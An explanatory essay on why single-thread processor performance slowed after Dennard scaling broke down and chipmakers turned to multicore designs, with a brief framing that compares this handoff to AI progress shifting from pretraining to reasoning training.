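# Microprocessor performance after the end of Dennard scaling, and what it suggests about AI progress after pretraining

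## The question and the measures needed to answer it

From the 1970s to the early 2000s, each new generation of computer processors ran existing programs faster than the last, with little or no work from programmers. Smaller transistors were a large part of the reason. Under Dennard scaling, a rule described in 1974, power per unit of chip area stays constant if a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink together. While the rule held, chipmakers could fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without overheating it. The rule broke down in the mid-2000s, and the speed of a single program began to rise much more slowly. Chipmakers turned to putting several processors on each chip, and a growing share of the heaviest computing moved to specialised chips such as graphics processors.

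When Dennard scaling ended, other sources of progress replaced it, as often happens in technology. Overall progress after such a change might keep its old pace, slow down, stall or jump ahead. Which of these happened to processors depends a good deal on what one measures, and people often treat quite different measures as the same.

### Transistors, cycles, cores and threads

A transistor is a tiny, electrically controlled switch. Circuits made of many transistors add, compare and store numbers. The first single-chip microprocessor, Intel's 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Large chips now have tens of billions or more.

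A clock signal keeps all these circuits in step. Each tick is a clock cycle, during which the circuits complete a small piece of work and pass on the result. A 3 GHz processor goes through three billion cycles a second, so each cycle lasts about a third of a nanosecond.

A program reaches the processor as a long list of simple instructions, such as loading a number, adding two numbers, or skipping ahead if a result is zero. A thread is one such sequence, and a core is a complete processor that can run a thread by itself. Single-thread performance is the speed at which one core runs a thread. A multicore chip has two or more cores, but a program written as a single thread can use only one of them at a time, so extra cores will not make it finish sooner.

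The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a committee study for the US National Academies, distinguishes responsiveness (how soon one request gets its answer) from throughput (how many requests a system handles in a given time). Extra cores can still raise throughput even if nobody rewrites the programs, because the operating system can run separate programs on separate cores. A company that serves huge numbers of web requests may do better with many slow processors than with a few fast ones, since it gets more total work for the same power.

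### The run-time equation

How long one thread takes on one core follows from a simple identity:

run time = instructions × cycles per instruction × time per cycle

The University of Vermont's *Basic performance metrics* (2025) gives an example with two processors. Processor A has a 3 GHz clock and averages two cycles per instruction. It runs a program of one billion instructions in 1 billion × 2 × ⅓ nanosecond, or about 0.67 seconds. Processor B has a slower clock, at 2 GHz, but averages only 1.2 cycles per instruction, so it finishes the same program sooner, in 0.60 seconds.

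Since run time is a product of three factors, there are three ways to make one thread finish sooner. The first is to cut the number of instructions. That number depends largely on the compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, but also on the processor's instruction set.

Processor designers used many of their extra transistors to cut the cycles per instruction. They added circuits that start several instructions in the same cycle, run them out of order when their inputs are ready, or start on the more likely side of a branch before the branch is decided. The gains are smaller than the specifications suggest. The National Research Council gives a peak of six instructions per cycle for IBM's Power 7 and four for Intel's Pentium, but says that sophisticated cores like these averaged only slightly more than one on many real programs.

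Finally, one can shorten the cycle, which is the same thing as raising the clock speed.

These factors interact. A higher clock frequency reduces the work a processor can do in each cycle, so the same task may need more cycles (LSU 2003, slides for a computer-architecture course at Louisiana State University). Programs also spend cycles waiting for memory. On most computers around 2011, fetching a number from main memory took more than 100 cycles. If the clock frequency doubles but memory gets no faster, each fetch takes twice as many cycles, so the average number of cycles per instruction rises and the program runs less than twice as fast.

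The equation has no term for the number of cores. A program gains from a second core only if a programmer (or, in easy cases, a compiler) splits it into threads that run at the same time, so that each core has fewer instructions to execute. Unlike the other three improvements, this one requires someone to change the software.

### Transistor count, clock speed and performance

Strictly, Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people often use the term to mean that computers keep getting faster. The doubling continued through the mid-2000s with little disruption. *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years*, by the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, extends the doubling forward from the 4004 and arrives at 54 billion transistors in 2020, which is the number in Nvidia's A100. The A100 is a graphics processor, though, so even this very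 regular trend doesn't follow a single kind of chip.

Clock speed, which advertisers liked to quote, is a poor guide to performance across different designs. In July 2001 Steve Jobs demonstrated an Apple computer with an 867 MHz processor completing a task in 45 seconds, against 82 seconds for a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4. The Apple machine used about 39 billion cycles and the Pentium about 139 billion. Apple had every reason to pick a task that favored its computer, but the example shows that a processor with twice the clock speed can still take longer if it needs more than twice as many cycles.

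Experts also use clock rate as shorthand for performance. The National Research Council warns in one chapter that clock frequency can be a misleading proxy for performance, yet the main chart in the same volume's summary uses it to measure processor performance. In a note under the chart, the Council acknowledges this and justifies it by saying that clock rate is a dominant factor. That is reasonable for the years when clock rates were rising quickly, but less so for the years after, when designers kept reducing the cycles per instruction.

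For a user, better performance means that a given program finishes sooner or that more work gets done per hour. Engineers measure this by timing a fixed set of test programs, called a benchmark, but the results can combine several causes. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* attributes later gains on SPECint, a standard benchmark for single-thread speed, mainly to compilers that automatically find parallel work in the test programs. Some of the apparent single-thread progress may therefore come from doing several things at once.

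The run-time equation connects the three quantities. According to Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, chipmakers used to double the transistor count every two or three years. The extra logic raised the number of instructions per cycle by about 1.4 times, and better energy efficiency allowed a clock about 1.4 times faster at the same power. Multiplied together, these gains doubled performance. Transistor count and speed therefore rose roughly in step for a long time, which is probably why people came to confuse them. In later generations the transistor count still doubled, but energy efficiency improved only enough to run the extra transistors at the old clock speed.

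A widely used chart, *48 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2020), plots transistor count, single-thread performance, clock frequency, power and number of cores as five separate series, which avoids conflating them.

None of the five is aggregate performance, or "total computing", which is computing output summed over kinds of chip and kinds of work. Its growth depends on how each kind is weighted. Suppose that over ten years the output of ordinary single-thread programs doubles while the output of highly parallel work grows a hundredfold. If the two start out equal in size, the total grows 51-fold. If parallel work starts as 1 percent of the total, the total grows only about threefold. Both figures are correct, and further measurement would not decide between them, so someone has to choose which mix of work matters.

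### Smooth paths, slowdowns, stalls and jumps

A paradigm is one way of turning inputs into performance, with its own growth curve and limit. A handoff is the period when one paradigm slows and another becomes the main source of gains.

The National Research Council describes several transitions between computing technologies before the 2000s. In 1954 engineers at Bell Laboratories built a computer called TRADIC from transistors instead of vacuum tubes. It was not quite as fast as the best tube machines, but it was much smaller and used far less power. By the late 1980s the bipolar transistors in high-end computers had reached their own power limit, and designers switched to field-effect transistors, which were individually slower but could be packed far more densely. In both cases the new technology was slower at first, so a new paradigm can eventually prevail without an immediate jump in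 performance.

A hypothetical total that stands at 100 and has been growing by 20 percent a year would reach about 249 in five years if it kept growing at that rate.

- A smooth path means that the growth rate stays about the same through the handoff, so the reading comes out near 249.
- A slowdown means that growth continues at a clearly lower rate. At 5 percent a year the reading would be about 128.
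- A stall means that growth stays close to zero for several years, so the reading is still around 100.
- A jump is a gain above trend, and its size is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that the gain equals.

For a measure that grows exponentially, the size of a jump is:

jump in years = ln(actual / expected) / ln(1 + earlier yearly growth)

Suppose the measure rises from 100 to 600 in five years. The ratio of actual to expected is 600/249, or about 2.41, and ln(2.41) / ln(1.20) is 4.8 years. Equivalently, at 20 percent a year the measure would have taken 9.8 years to reach 600, which is 4.8 years longer than it actually took.

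*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* takes this second route. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group that searched the history of technology for sudden leaps to judge how likely one is in AI. The researchers convert the progress since the last data point into years at the past rate, then subtract the years that actually passed. They call a jump of ten years or more "substantial" and one of a hundred years or more "large". For a linear trend, they divide the progress by a fixed yearly amount and need no logarithms. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

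By this convention, catching up to the earlier trend does not count as a jump. If a technology stands still for decades and then makes up all the lost ground at once, its actual value equals its expected value, so the jump, measured as the logarithm of their ratio, is zero. This assumes that the expected value is projected from the last record before the standstill. Projecting from a point during the standstill, at the pre-standstill growth rate, gives a lower expected value and therefore a jump.

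The choice of baseline matters even more. If the invented measure had been growing by 5 percent a year instead of 20, the same reading of 600 would be a jump of about 32 years. A ten-year jump is harder to achieve when the trend is fast. According to the National Research Council, processor performance on standard benchmarks grew by more than 50 percent a year between 1985 and 2004. At 50 percent a year, a ten-year jump requires a result about 58 times the trend value. A new kind of chip could be ten times better than anyone expected and still fall short, while a much smaller improvement would qualify after a long slowdown. A jump in years is therefore hard to interpret without the earlier growth rate.

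AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends it covers. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat this share as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive energy per unit of weight. In telecommunications, the researchers found no jump of even ten years in the product of bandwidth and distance between 1840 and 2015, although the technology changed several times in that period.

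The jump measure can also miss a lasting change in the growth rate. Taken as one linear series, land speed records show no jump of ten years or more, yet around the arrival of jet-propelled cars their growth rate rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. Because a handoff can leave the total growing faster without producing a jump, one has to compare growth rates before and after it as well as look for jumps.

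### The AI terms

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained in several stages. In the first, pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. A later stage, reasoning training, uses reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. In this case, the reward goes to correct answers that the model reaches through long chains of intermediate steps. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. It is closely connected to reasoning training, because a model that writes out hundreds of intermediate steps uses more computation per answer.

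According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, earlier gains came largely from using bigger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining. Since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training (training after pretraining, including reasoning training) and from extra computation when models are used. Developers also kept training larger models over this period, so the older source of gains had not been exhausted.

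The processor case comes up in debates on AI because it looks like an earlier instance of the same change. In *Scaling Laws*, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) likened people who saw slowing pretraining as the end of AI progress to people who judged processors by clock speed alone and missed the gains from multicore chips. Processor performance has also been measured for about half a century, whereas reasoning training has only a few years of measurements.

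## 1974–2003: how smaller transistors made single programs faster

Dennard (1981) recalled that IBM set up a small research group in 1970 to work out what finer printing techniques could do for transistors. The group worked on the field-effect transistor, in which a voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow through a channel in the silicon beneath it. Others had already studied the question, and the Computer History Museum's *1974* lists a 1962 report on whether such transistors would still work if scaled down. Dennard scaling takes its name from the IBM group's 1974 paper.

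In that paper, *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) started from a typical commercial transistor with a channel about 5 micrometers (µm, thousandths of a millimeter) long. They divided the voltages and every dimension by five, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, and raised the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon fivefold. Since voltage and distance shrank together, the electric field inside the transistor stayed the same, so the small transistor should have behaved like a scaled-down version of the large one. They built both to check. With the axes rescaled by a factor of five, the two sets of current curves looked very similar, although charge moved about 10 percent less freely through the more heavily doped silicon.

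A circuit made of the smaller transistors switches five times as fast, uses a twenty-fifth of the power and takes up a twenty-fifth of the area. Power per unit of area therefore stays the same, and Dennard and his colleagues concluded that packing many more circuits onto a chip would leave the cooling problem "essentially unchanged".

They also pointed out that two things do not improve in this way. A signal takes as long as before to travel along a scaled-down wire, because the wire's resistance rises by the same factor as its capacitance falls. A transistor also still needs the same swing in gate voltage to shut off its current properly. This limit became serious for processors only after 2003.

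### Deriving the rule from the power formula

Dynamic power is the power a chip uses by switching its transistors on and off:

P = activity × C × V² × f

Activity is the share of transistors that switch in an average clock cycle. C is capacitance, the charge a circuit has to move per volt. V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Voltage is squared because raising it increases both the charge moved and the energy per unit of charge.

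Chipmakers introduced a new manufacturing generation every two or three years, and each one shrank transistor dimensions to about 0.7 of their previous size. Shekhar Borkar, who ran Intel's circuit research laboratory, calculated the effect on speed in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar 1999). Capacitance is proportional to a transistor's area divided by the thickness of its insulating layer, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.7 of its previous value. Switching time is the charge a circuit moves divided by the current. If voltage also falls to 0.7, the charge (capacitance times voltage) falls to 0.49 and the current to 0.7, so the switching time falls to 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7. The clock can then run 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast.

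The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the previous generation, with activity unchanged.

| Quantity | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2.04 |

If the voltage falls, designers get twice as many transistors in the same space, running 43 percent faster, with no extra heat. If the voltage stays fixed, power density doubles with every generation. It can rise even more, because a fixed voltage also drives more current through the smaller transistor. In the simplest transistor model, the clock speed could then double, and running the chip at that speed would nearly triple the power density.

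### How closely the industry followed the rule

Chipmakers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts for four generations, from 2 µm technology in the early 1980s to 0.5 µm in the mid-1990s, according to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues. Keeping the old voltage made new chips compatible with existing systems. By the arithmetic above, four generations at a fixed voltage raise power density about sixteenfold.

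Chipmakers could do this because they had just solved an earlier power problem. In the 1980s they moved from nMOS circuits, which can draw current even when nothing is switching, to CMOS circuits, which draw current mainly while switching. A CMOS processor used roughly a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS one. This was a one-time saving, and by the mid-1990s designers had used up most of it.

After that the voltage did fall, but estimates of how fast differ. Horowitz and colleagues report that it fell in proportion to feature size (the nominal size of the smallest details on a chip), at about 10 volts per µm, until the 0.13 µm generation. In *CPU DB*, a study of 790 processors, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, including Horowitz, found that it fell more slowly, roughly with the square root of feature size. Their fitted exponent was 0.63, between a square root (0.5) and strict proportion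 (1).

Most of the difference seems to come from the starting point. The proportional line starts at 5 volts, whereas the CPU DB fit starts after chipmakers had already dropped to 3.3 volts. Both end at about 1.3 volts for 0.13 µm. The square root seems to fit the later generations better. In a 2005 tutorial, IBM put the voltage scaling factor at 0.85 per generation instead of the ideal 0.7, which is close to the square root of 0.7 (0.84).

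Power density therefore rose even in the best years of Dennard scaling. According to Danowitz and colleagues, it increased more than 32-fold between 1985, when Intel released the 80386, and 2005. Feature size shrank 16-fold between the 80386 and a Pentium 4, so under Dennard's rule voltage should have fallen 16-fold and frequency risen 16-fold. Instead, voltage fell about fourfold and frequency rose 200-fold. Voltage was thus about four times too high, which multiplies power density by 16, and frequency was 12.5 times too high. Together these differences should have raised power density 200-fold.

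The actual increase was much smaller because designers also found ways to save power, such as clock gating, which stops the clock in idle parts of the chip.

Horowitz and colleagues attribute most of the rise in power density to the techniques designers used to gain performance, such as deeper pipelines. Supply voltage also fell less than Dennard scaling called for, and this mattered at least as much according to the CPU DB figures, though those figures include the years when chips stayed at 5 volts.

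### Clocks that outran the transistors

Borkar found that Intel's clock frequencies doubled with each generation, although faster transistors alone would have multiplied them by only 1.43. Much of the extra speed came from pipelining.

A logic gate is a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation. Each clock cycle must last long enough for a signal to pass through the longest chain of gates it has to cross before the next tick. Suppose an instruction has to pass through 60 gates in a row. If it does so in one cycle, the clock can tick only once every 60 gate delays. If designers instead divide the chain into three stages of 20 gates, with small storage circuits between them to hold the intermediate results, the clock can tick almost three times as often. Each instruction now takes three cycles, so it finishes no sooner, but a new one can start at every tick. Up to three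 instructions are in progress at once, and ideally almost three times as many finish per second.

The 80386's pipeline had two stages, one to fetch an instruction and one to execute it. The Prescott version of the Pentium 4, which Intel released in early 2004, had more than 30. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that if clock speeds had risen only as fast as gate speeds, processors around 2012 would have run at about 500 MHz.

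Deeper pipelines also have drawbacks. The processor has to fetch new instructions before it has computed which way a branch will go, so it predicts the direction. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work it began on the predicted path, and a longer pipeline usually wastes more cycles. The storage circuits between stages also take time and use power, so splitting a stage that contains only a few gates gains little.

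Designers also sped up the gates themselves. Borkar describes "domino" circuits, which cut gate delay by about 30 percent but used 50 percent more power. Both methods used more power to gain speed, which was reasonable while chips could still run hotter.

### More work in each cycle

The other way to speed up a thread was to execute more of its instructions at the same time. For example, in the three steps x = a + b, y = c × d, and z = x + y, the first two do not depend on each other, so a processor with enough circuits can do both at once, but the third has to wait for their results. Instruction-level parallelism is the extent to which a thread's instructions can overlap like this without changing the result.

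Designers used many transistors to find such overlaps. Out-of-order execution lets a processor work on later instructions while an earlier one waits for data from memory. Speculative execution lets it predict which path the program will take at a branch and start on those instructions early, but it has to discard the results if the prediction is wrong.

Caches reduced the time processors spent waiting for slow main memory. A cache is a small, fast memory on the processor chip that keeps copies of recently used data. A miss occurs when the data is not there and the processor has to go to main memory. Each miss takes more cycles as the clock gets faster, so when the clock speed doubles, designers have to halve the number of misses to keep the share of time lost to waiting the same. As a rule of thumb, the number of misses is inversely proportional to the square root of cache size, so halving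 it takes a cache four times as large.

All of these techniques gave diminishing returns. Pollack's rule, which takes its name from the Intel engineer Fred Pollack, is that the performance of a core grows with the square root of its complexity:

performance ∝ √complexity

Here, complexity means a core's transistor count or area. A core twice as complex is only about 41 percent faster, so doubling performance takes four times the complexity.

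Danowitz and colleagues tested the rule after adjusting for differences in manufacturing technology. They found an exponent of 0.46 for area and 0.37 for transistor count, and described both as close to the rule's 0.5. That is fair for area, but with an exponent of 0.37, doubling the number of transistors raises performance by only 29 percent, and multiplying it by ten raises performance by a factor of 2.3 instead of the rule's 3.2.

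Doubling the transistors in a core made it only about 1.4 times as fast, which was acceptable as long as each generation supplied twice as many transistors for the same power. If the power per transistor stops falling, the same speedup takes roughly twice the power.

### Separating manufacturing from design

Processors gained speed from both faster transistors and better designs, so comparing an old processor with a new one doesn't show how much each contributed. The best test would be to manufacture the old designs with new technology, but nobody is going to do that for hundreds of processors. Danowitz and colleagues estimated the result instead.

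They first put all the processors on one performance scale, the SPEC 2006 benchmark. Most older machines had results only from earlier benchmarks, so the researchers found systems with scores on two versions and used the average ratio between them as a conversion factor. They then measured the speed of each manufacturing technology by the delay of a standard gate, an inverter that drives four identical inverters. The estimated performance of an old design in a new technology is:

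old performance × (old gate delay / new gate delay)

For example, if a processor scores 2 and the new gates are four times as fast, its estimated score is 8. This assumes waiting for memory takes up the same share of time as before. The researchers therefore also quadrupled the old design's cache for each of the two doublings in clock speed, making it 16 times as large, and included the extra area and energy in the design's totals.

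The study concluded that manufacturing and design contributed nearly equally to the gains since the 80386. Because the contributions multiply, equal shares mean that each improved performance by a similar factor. Other figures in the study suggest that design contributed somewhat more. The study estimates that design and software together improved performance about a hundredfold. It also estimates that if clock speed had risen only as fast as gate speed, it would have gone from the 80386's 16 MHz to 500 MHz, which implies that gates became about 30 times faster. These figures are rounded and extend past 2003 to about 2011, so they do not support a very exact split.

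The division also depends on what counts as manufacturing. This method counts only faster gates as manufacturing and everything else as design. But out-of-order execution and large caches need many transistors, which designers had only because manufacturing made transistors smaller. The two halves were therefore not independent sources of progress, and a problem with transistor scaling could hold back both. The design share also includes better compilers. On Libquantum, one of the SPEC 2006 tests, scores rose 18-fold on the same hardware because compilers got better at optimizing its main loop.

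### What people expected around 2000

In the early 2000s, Intel expected to ship processors running at 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade, according to Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors*. The recent trend implied even faster clocks. Doubling every generation from 3 GHz in 2002 would have reached 48 GHz by 2010, after four generations. If clock speed rose only as fast as transistor speed, by 1.43 times per generation, it would have reached about 12.5 GHz, which roughly matches Intel's forecast.

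People at the same company were warning about power. Borkar had calculated in 1999 what would happen if, with each generation, frequency kept doubling, voltage kept falling by 30 percent, chips kept growing by 25 percent in size, and the capacitance that switches kept growing by 30 to 35 percent. Together, these trends would multiply a chip's power by about 1.6 per generation. He projected that power would rise from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 watts in 2010, or around 10,000 watts if voltage stopped falling. Chips of the 0.6 µm generation had already passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate.

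Borkar used the 2,000-watt processor to show that the trends could not all continue, and he proposed limiting the size of chips. A chip about 15 mm across would stay near 100 watts, and one about 22 mm across would stay near 200. He also wanted voltage to keep falling, although he warned that this would increase leakage, the current that flows through transistors when they are off. By October 2003, according to *Getting Gigascale Chips* (2003), leakage was approaching half of total power, the point at which lowering the voltage further stops making sense.

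Patrick Gelsinger of Intel brought the warning to a larger audience in February 2001, in a keynote to a conference of more than 3,000 chip engineers. In the accompanying paper, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) expected Moore's law to hold for another decade but named power, declining instruction-level parallelism and design complexity as three limits on what designers could do with the transistors. The Register (2001) reported that he told the audience nobody wants to carry a nuclear reactor onto a plane in a laptop. In IT World Canada's *Intel sees a roadblock ahead*, he said that the industry had so far cared only about performance and now had to work on performance per watt.

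Intel's managers were also changing their message. When the company demonstrated a 3.5 GHz Pentium 4, Intel executive Paul Otellini called gigahertz "necessary but not sufficient", according to Computerworld's *Intel previews 3.5 GHz Pentium 4*. He said future processors would have to use less power and do more work in parallel.

These warnings were not predictions that single programs would soon stop getting much faster. Most came with proposed remedies, and Intel was optimistic about some of them. In November 2001 Intel announced a new transistor structure that it hoped would remove the power barrier and keep Moore's law on pace.

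Some of the warnings were accurate about timing, though. Corcoran (2001) reported in April of that year that many of the heat problems could arrive within two chip generations, or about four years. A new factory took about two years and more than $1.5 billion to build, so chipmakers had to commit the money before anyone knew whether the remedies would work.

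## 2004–2007: the power limit and the switch to several cores

By the early 2000s, the supply voltage of new processors had fallen to a little over 1 volt. Dennard scaling required chipmakers to keep lowering the voltage, but each further cut now increased leakage so much that it saved little or no power.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a certain level, the threshold voltage, and it switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that level. Suppose the supply is 1.2 volts and the threshold is 0.35 volts, which leaves a margin of 0.85 volts. If designers cut the supply by 30 percent and leave the threshold alone, the margin shrinks by 42 percent, and the transistor is slower than Dennard's rule predicts. To get the predicted speed, they have to cut the threshold by 30 percent too.

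However, a transistor never turns off completely. Even with the gate at zero volts some current leaks through, and the amount rises exponentially as the threshold falls:

leakage current ∝ 10^(−threshold voltage / S)

S is the voltage step that changes the current tenfold. It depends on the thermal energy of the electrons, which doesn't fall as transistors shrink, and at room temperature S can't be less than about 0.06 volts. If S is 0.1 volts, a reasonable figure for a warm chip, lowering the threshold by 30 percent, from 0.35 to 0.245 volts, multiplies the leakage current by about 11. Another 30 percent cut multiplies it by a further 5.4. Over these two generations, the switching power of each transistor falls to about a quarter, but its leakage current rises about 60-fold.

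Designers could ignore such increases while leakage was a thousandth of a chip's power, but by 2003 its share was approaching half. Clock gating doesn't help, because the current leaks whether or not the transistors are switching. Markov (2014) writes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that designers keep the supply voltage far enough above the threshold voltage to get fast, reliable circuits with low leakage. After falling for many years, the supply voltage settled between 0.5 and 2 volts.

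Dennard's rule also requires a thinner insulating layer under the gate. By 2004, the thinnest parts of a transistor were five or six layers of atoms thick, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), a summary of a New York Times report. Electrons can tunnel through an insulator that thin, which adds a second kind of leakage.

AnandTech, a hardware review site, reported around early 2005 that the fastest Pentium 4 gave off up to 115 watts. Estimates of the share due to leakage ranged from 35 to 50 percent, or about 40 to 58 watts that did no computing. The site estimated that a Pentium 4 made with 45-nanometer technology, two generations ahead, would use up to 250 watts if nobody found a way to reduce leakage.

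With the voltage fixed, power density rises by about 43 percent per generation even at a constant clock speed, because the same area holds 2.04 times as many transistors, each with 0.7 times the capacitance.

### Heat, and the limits of a single instruction stream

The power limit was partly commercial. Engineers knew how to cool hotter chips, so chipmakers could have let power rise for a while longer, as they had before. *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (Ghose, 2024) gives a rated power of 3.5 watts for a top Intel processor in 1989 and 34.5 watts for one in 1999. The 115-watt Pentium 4 came about five years later. But each increase needed a larger heat sink or a louder fan, and profit margins on PCs were too low for expensive cooling. Paul Otellini, by then Intel's president, said in CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* that "you just can't ship desktop processors at 150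 W". Few people would have wanted a chip that hot in a home computer, let alone a laptop.

A faster clock was also becoming less useful. *The Microarchitecture of the Intel Pentium 4 Processor on 90nm Technology* (2004), from Intel's technical journal, notes that processors were spending a growing share of their time waiting for data from memory. If a program spends half its time waiting, doubling the clock speed makes it only 1.33 times as fast. Signals also needed more than one cycle to cross the chip, so designers had to add pipeline stages and repeaters (circuits that boost a signal along a wire), which used power.

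The remaining option was to execute more instructions per cycle, but there was not much left to gain. The circuits that search for independent instructions quickly become more complex as they search further ahead. *A Retrospective Recount of Computer Architecture Research* (Anjum, Hwu and Xiong, 2019) reports that design teams struggled to find enough parallel work to keep additional execution circuits busy. AnandTech put the realistic ceiling at a little over two instructions per cycle, about twice what processors then achieved.

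Branches are a large part of the problem. A 30-stage pipeline with three instructions in each stage holds 90 instructions. If one in five is a branch, the processor has guessed the direction of 18 branches before it knows whether the first guess was right. With 95 percent accuracy per branch, all 18 guesses are right only 40 percent of the time. With 99 percent accuracy, that rises only to 83 percent.

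### Intel gives up on the clock

The Pentium 4 used a design Intel called NetBurst, which relied on very deep pipelines and a fast clock. In 2002 Intel was still telling developers that NetBurst could reach 10 GHz. By November of that year the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.06 GHz, twice the speed of two years earlier. Over the next two and a half years, according to AnandTech, the top clock speed rose only about 25 percent, to 3.8 GHz.

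Prescott, the 90-nanometer version of the Pentium 4, reached 3.8 GHz, but Intel had expected to take it to 5 GHz. AnandTech blamed the shortfall on the design as well as the manufacturing technology. Prescott's adders ran at twice the speed of the rest of the chip, which required fast-switching transistors that leaked more current, and its long pipeline needed extra logic and repeaters. AMD's competing Athlon 64 had much less trouble with leakage, partly because AMD built it on an insulating layer. AnandTech concluded that Intel had made its pipelines too deep too quickly, and that single-core processors still had a future.

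In early May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to Prescott, along with Jayhawk, a related server chip. eWeek reported that the engineers would move to dual-core projects and that Intel would have dual-core chips in its entire line by the end of 2005. According to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*, the change brought dual-core designs forward by about 12 to 18 months.

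Intel gave inconsistent explanations. A spokesperson told IT World Canada that the decision had nothing to do with engineering or manufacturing difficulties, although reports had described Tejas as even more power-hungry than Prescott. Soon afterwards, Otellini told analysts that heat was the root cause of the change, which he called a "right-hand turn". He said Intel would otherwise have hit a "power wall", but he also claimed that 90-nanometer technology had no power problem. InternetNews' *Intel's Menu Chocked with Dual-Core, Mobile Chips* quoted an analyst who pointed out that the two statements were hard to reconcile. Otellini's account of the heat is more credible than the spokesperson's denial because it was an awkward admission for Intel's president.

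Intel planned to sell a 4 GHz Pentium 4 by the end of 2004, but in July it postponed the chip to early 2005, and on October 14 it cancelled the plan. A spokesperson gave no specific reason, according to Semiconductor Digest (2004). *Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips*, a Financial Times report (London, 2004), described the decision as the end of a 30-year strategy and named heat and slow memory among the causes. Intel would instead rely on larger caches and on chips with two slower processors. It had raised the clock speed of its PC chips more than 750-fold since the 5 MHz 8088 of 1979, according to Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*.

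The first PCs with dual-core Intel chips went on sale on April 18, 2005. They contained the Pentium Extreme Edition 840, a 130-watt chip for enthusiasts. The Register's *Intel launches dual-core Pentium Extreme Edition* (2005) reported that Intel and AMD had both brought their launches forward to beat each other. AMD followed three days later with a dual-core Opteron for servers, and on May 31 with the Athlon 64 X2 for desktops.

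AMD claimed that its dual-core Opteron outperformed its single-core chips by up to 90 percent on application servers (*AMD launches Dual-Core processors for servers and workstations*, 2005). For the X2, it claimed gains of up to 80 percent on selected media and productivity programs (AMD, 2005). These were the manufacturer's best cases, for software that could already use two cores.

Buyers did not have to pay extra for the second core. In late May Intel priced its cheapest mainstream dual-core chip, the Pentium D 820, at $241 in bulk, while its new single-core Pentium 4 670 cost $851.

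In 2006 Intel replaced NetBurst with the Core 2 Duo, whose design descended from a laptop chip. According to Ghose, the new processor had a 14-stage pipeline and an initial top clock speed of 2.67 GHz, compared with 31 stages and 3.8 GHz for the last NetBurst chips. A shorter pipeline loses fewer cycles when the processor wrongly predicts which instructions come next, so any loss of performance on a single program was smaller than the drop in clock speed suggests.

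### Two slower cores for the power of one

The argument for two cores follows from the dynamic power formula. Voltage and frequency usually fall together, because a circuit needs less voltage to run at a slower clock. If designers reduce both to 80 percent, a core uses

0.8² × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51 percent of its original power. Two such cores use about 102 percent, almost the same as one core at full speed. Together they can do up to 1.6 times as much work per second. But a program that uses only one core runs at 0.8 times its former speed.

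The Extreme Edition 840 comes fairly close to this calculation. Its two cores ran at 3.2 GHz, or 84 percent of the 3.8 GHz of the fastest single-core Pentium 4. If voltage fell in proportion, the dual-core chip should have used 19 percent more power than the single-core one. It was rated at 130 watts and the single-core chip at 115, a difference of 13 percent, though rated power is only a rough guide to what a chip uses.

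Using the same transistors for one bigger core was less attractive. Borkar, the Intel researcher who had warned about power in 1999, estimated that two smaller processors could deliver 70 to 80 percent more performance, against 40 percent for one large one. AnandTech objected that the large processor's 40 percent comes on a wide range of programs without software changes, while the 70 to 80 percent is easy to get only on a few. Borkar's figure suits a server handling many separate requests, but AnandTech's objection holds for an old single-threaded program on a desktop.

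The calculation also depends on being able to lower the voltage, which chipmakers were finding difficult. Ghose gives the example of a hypothetical processor that normally runs at 1.2 volts and cannot work reliably below 1.0 volts, 83 percent of its normal voltage. Once the voltage reaches that limit, designers can still slow the clock, but power then falls only in proportion to frequency.

The table shows the throughput achievable with a fixed amount of dynamic power, both when the voltage can fall freely and when it cannot go below 80 percent of normal. The figures exclude leakage and are for work that divides perfectly among the cores.

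| Cores | Speed of each, no voltage floor | Total throughput | Speed of each, floor at 80 percent | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 2.52 | 0.39 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 1.56 |

Because voltage has a floor, slowing the cores down gives only a one-time gain. After that, twice as many cores on the same power must each run at half the speed, so total throughput stays the same.

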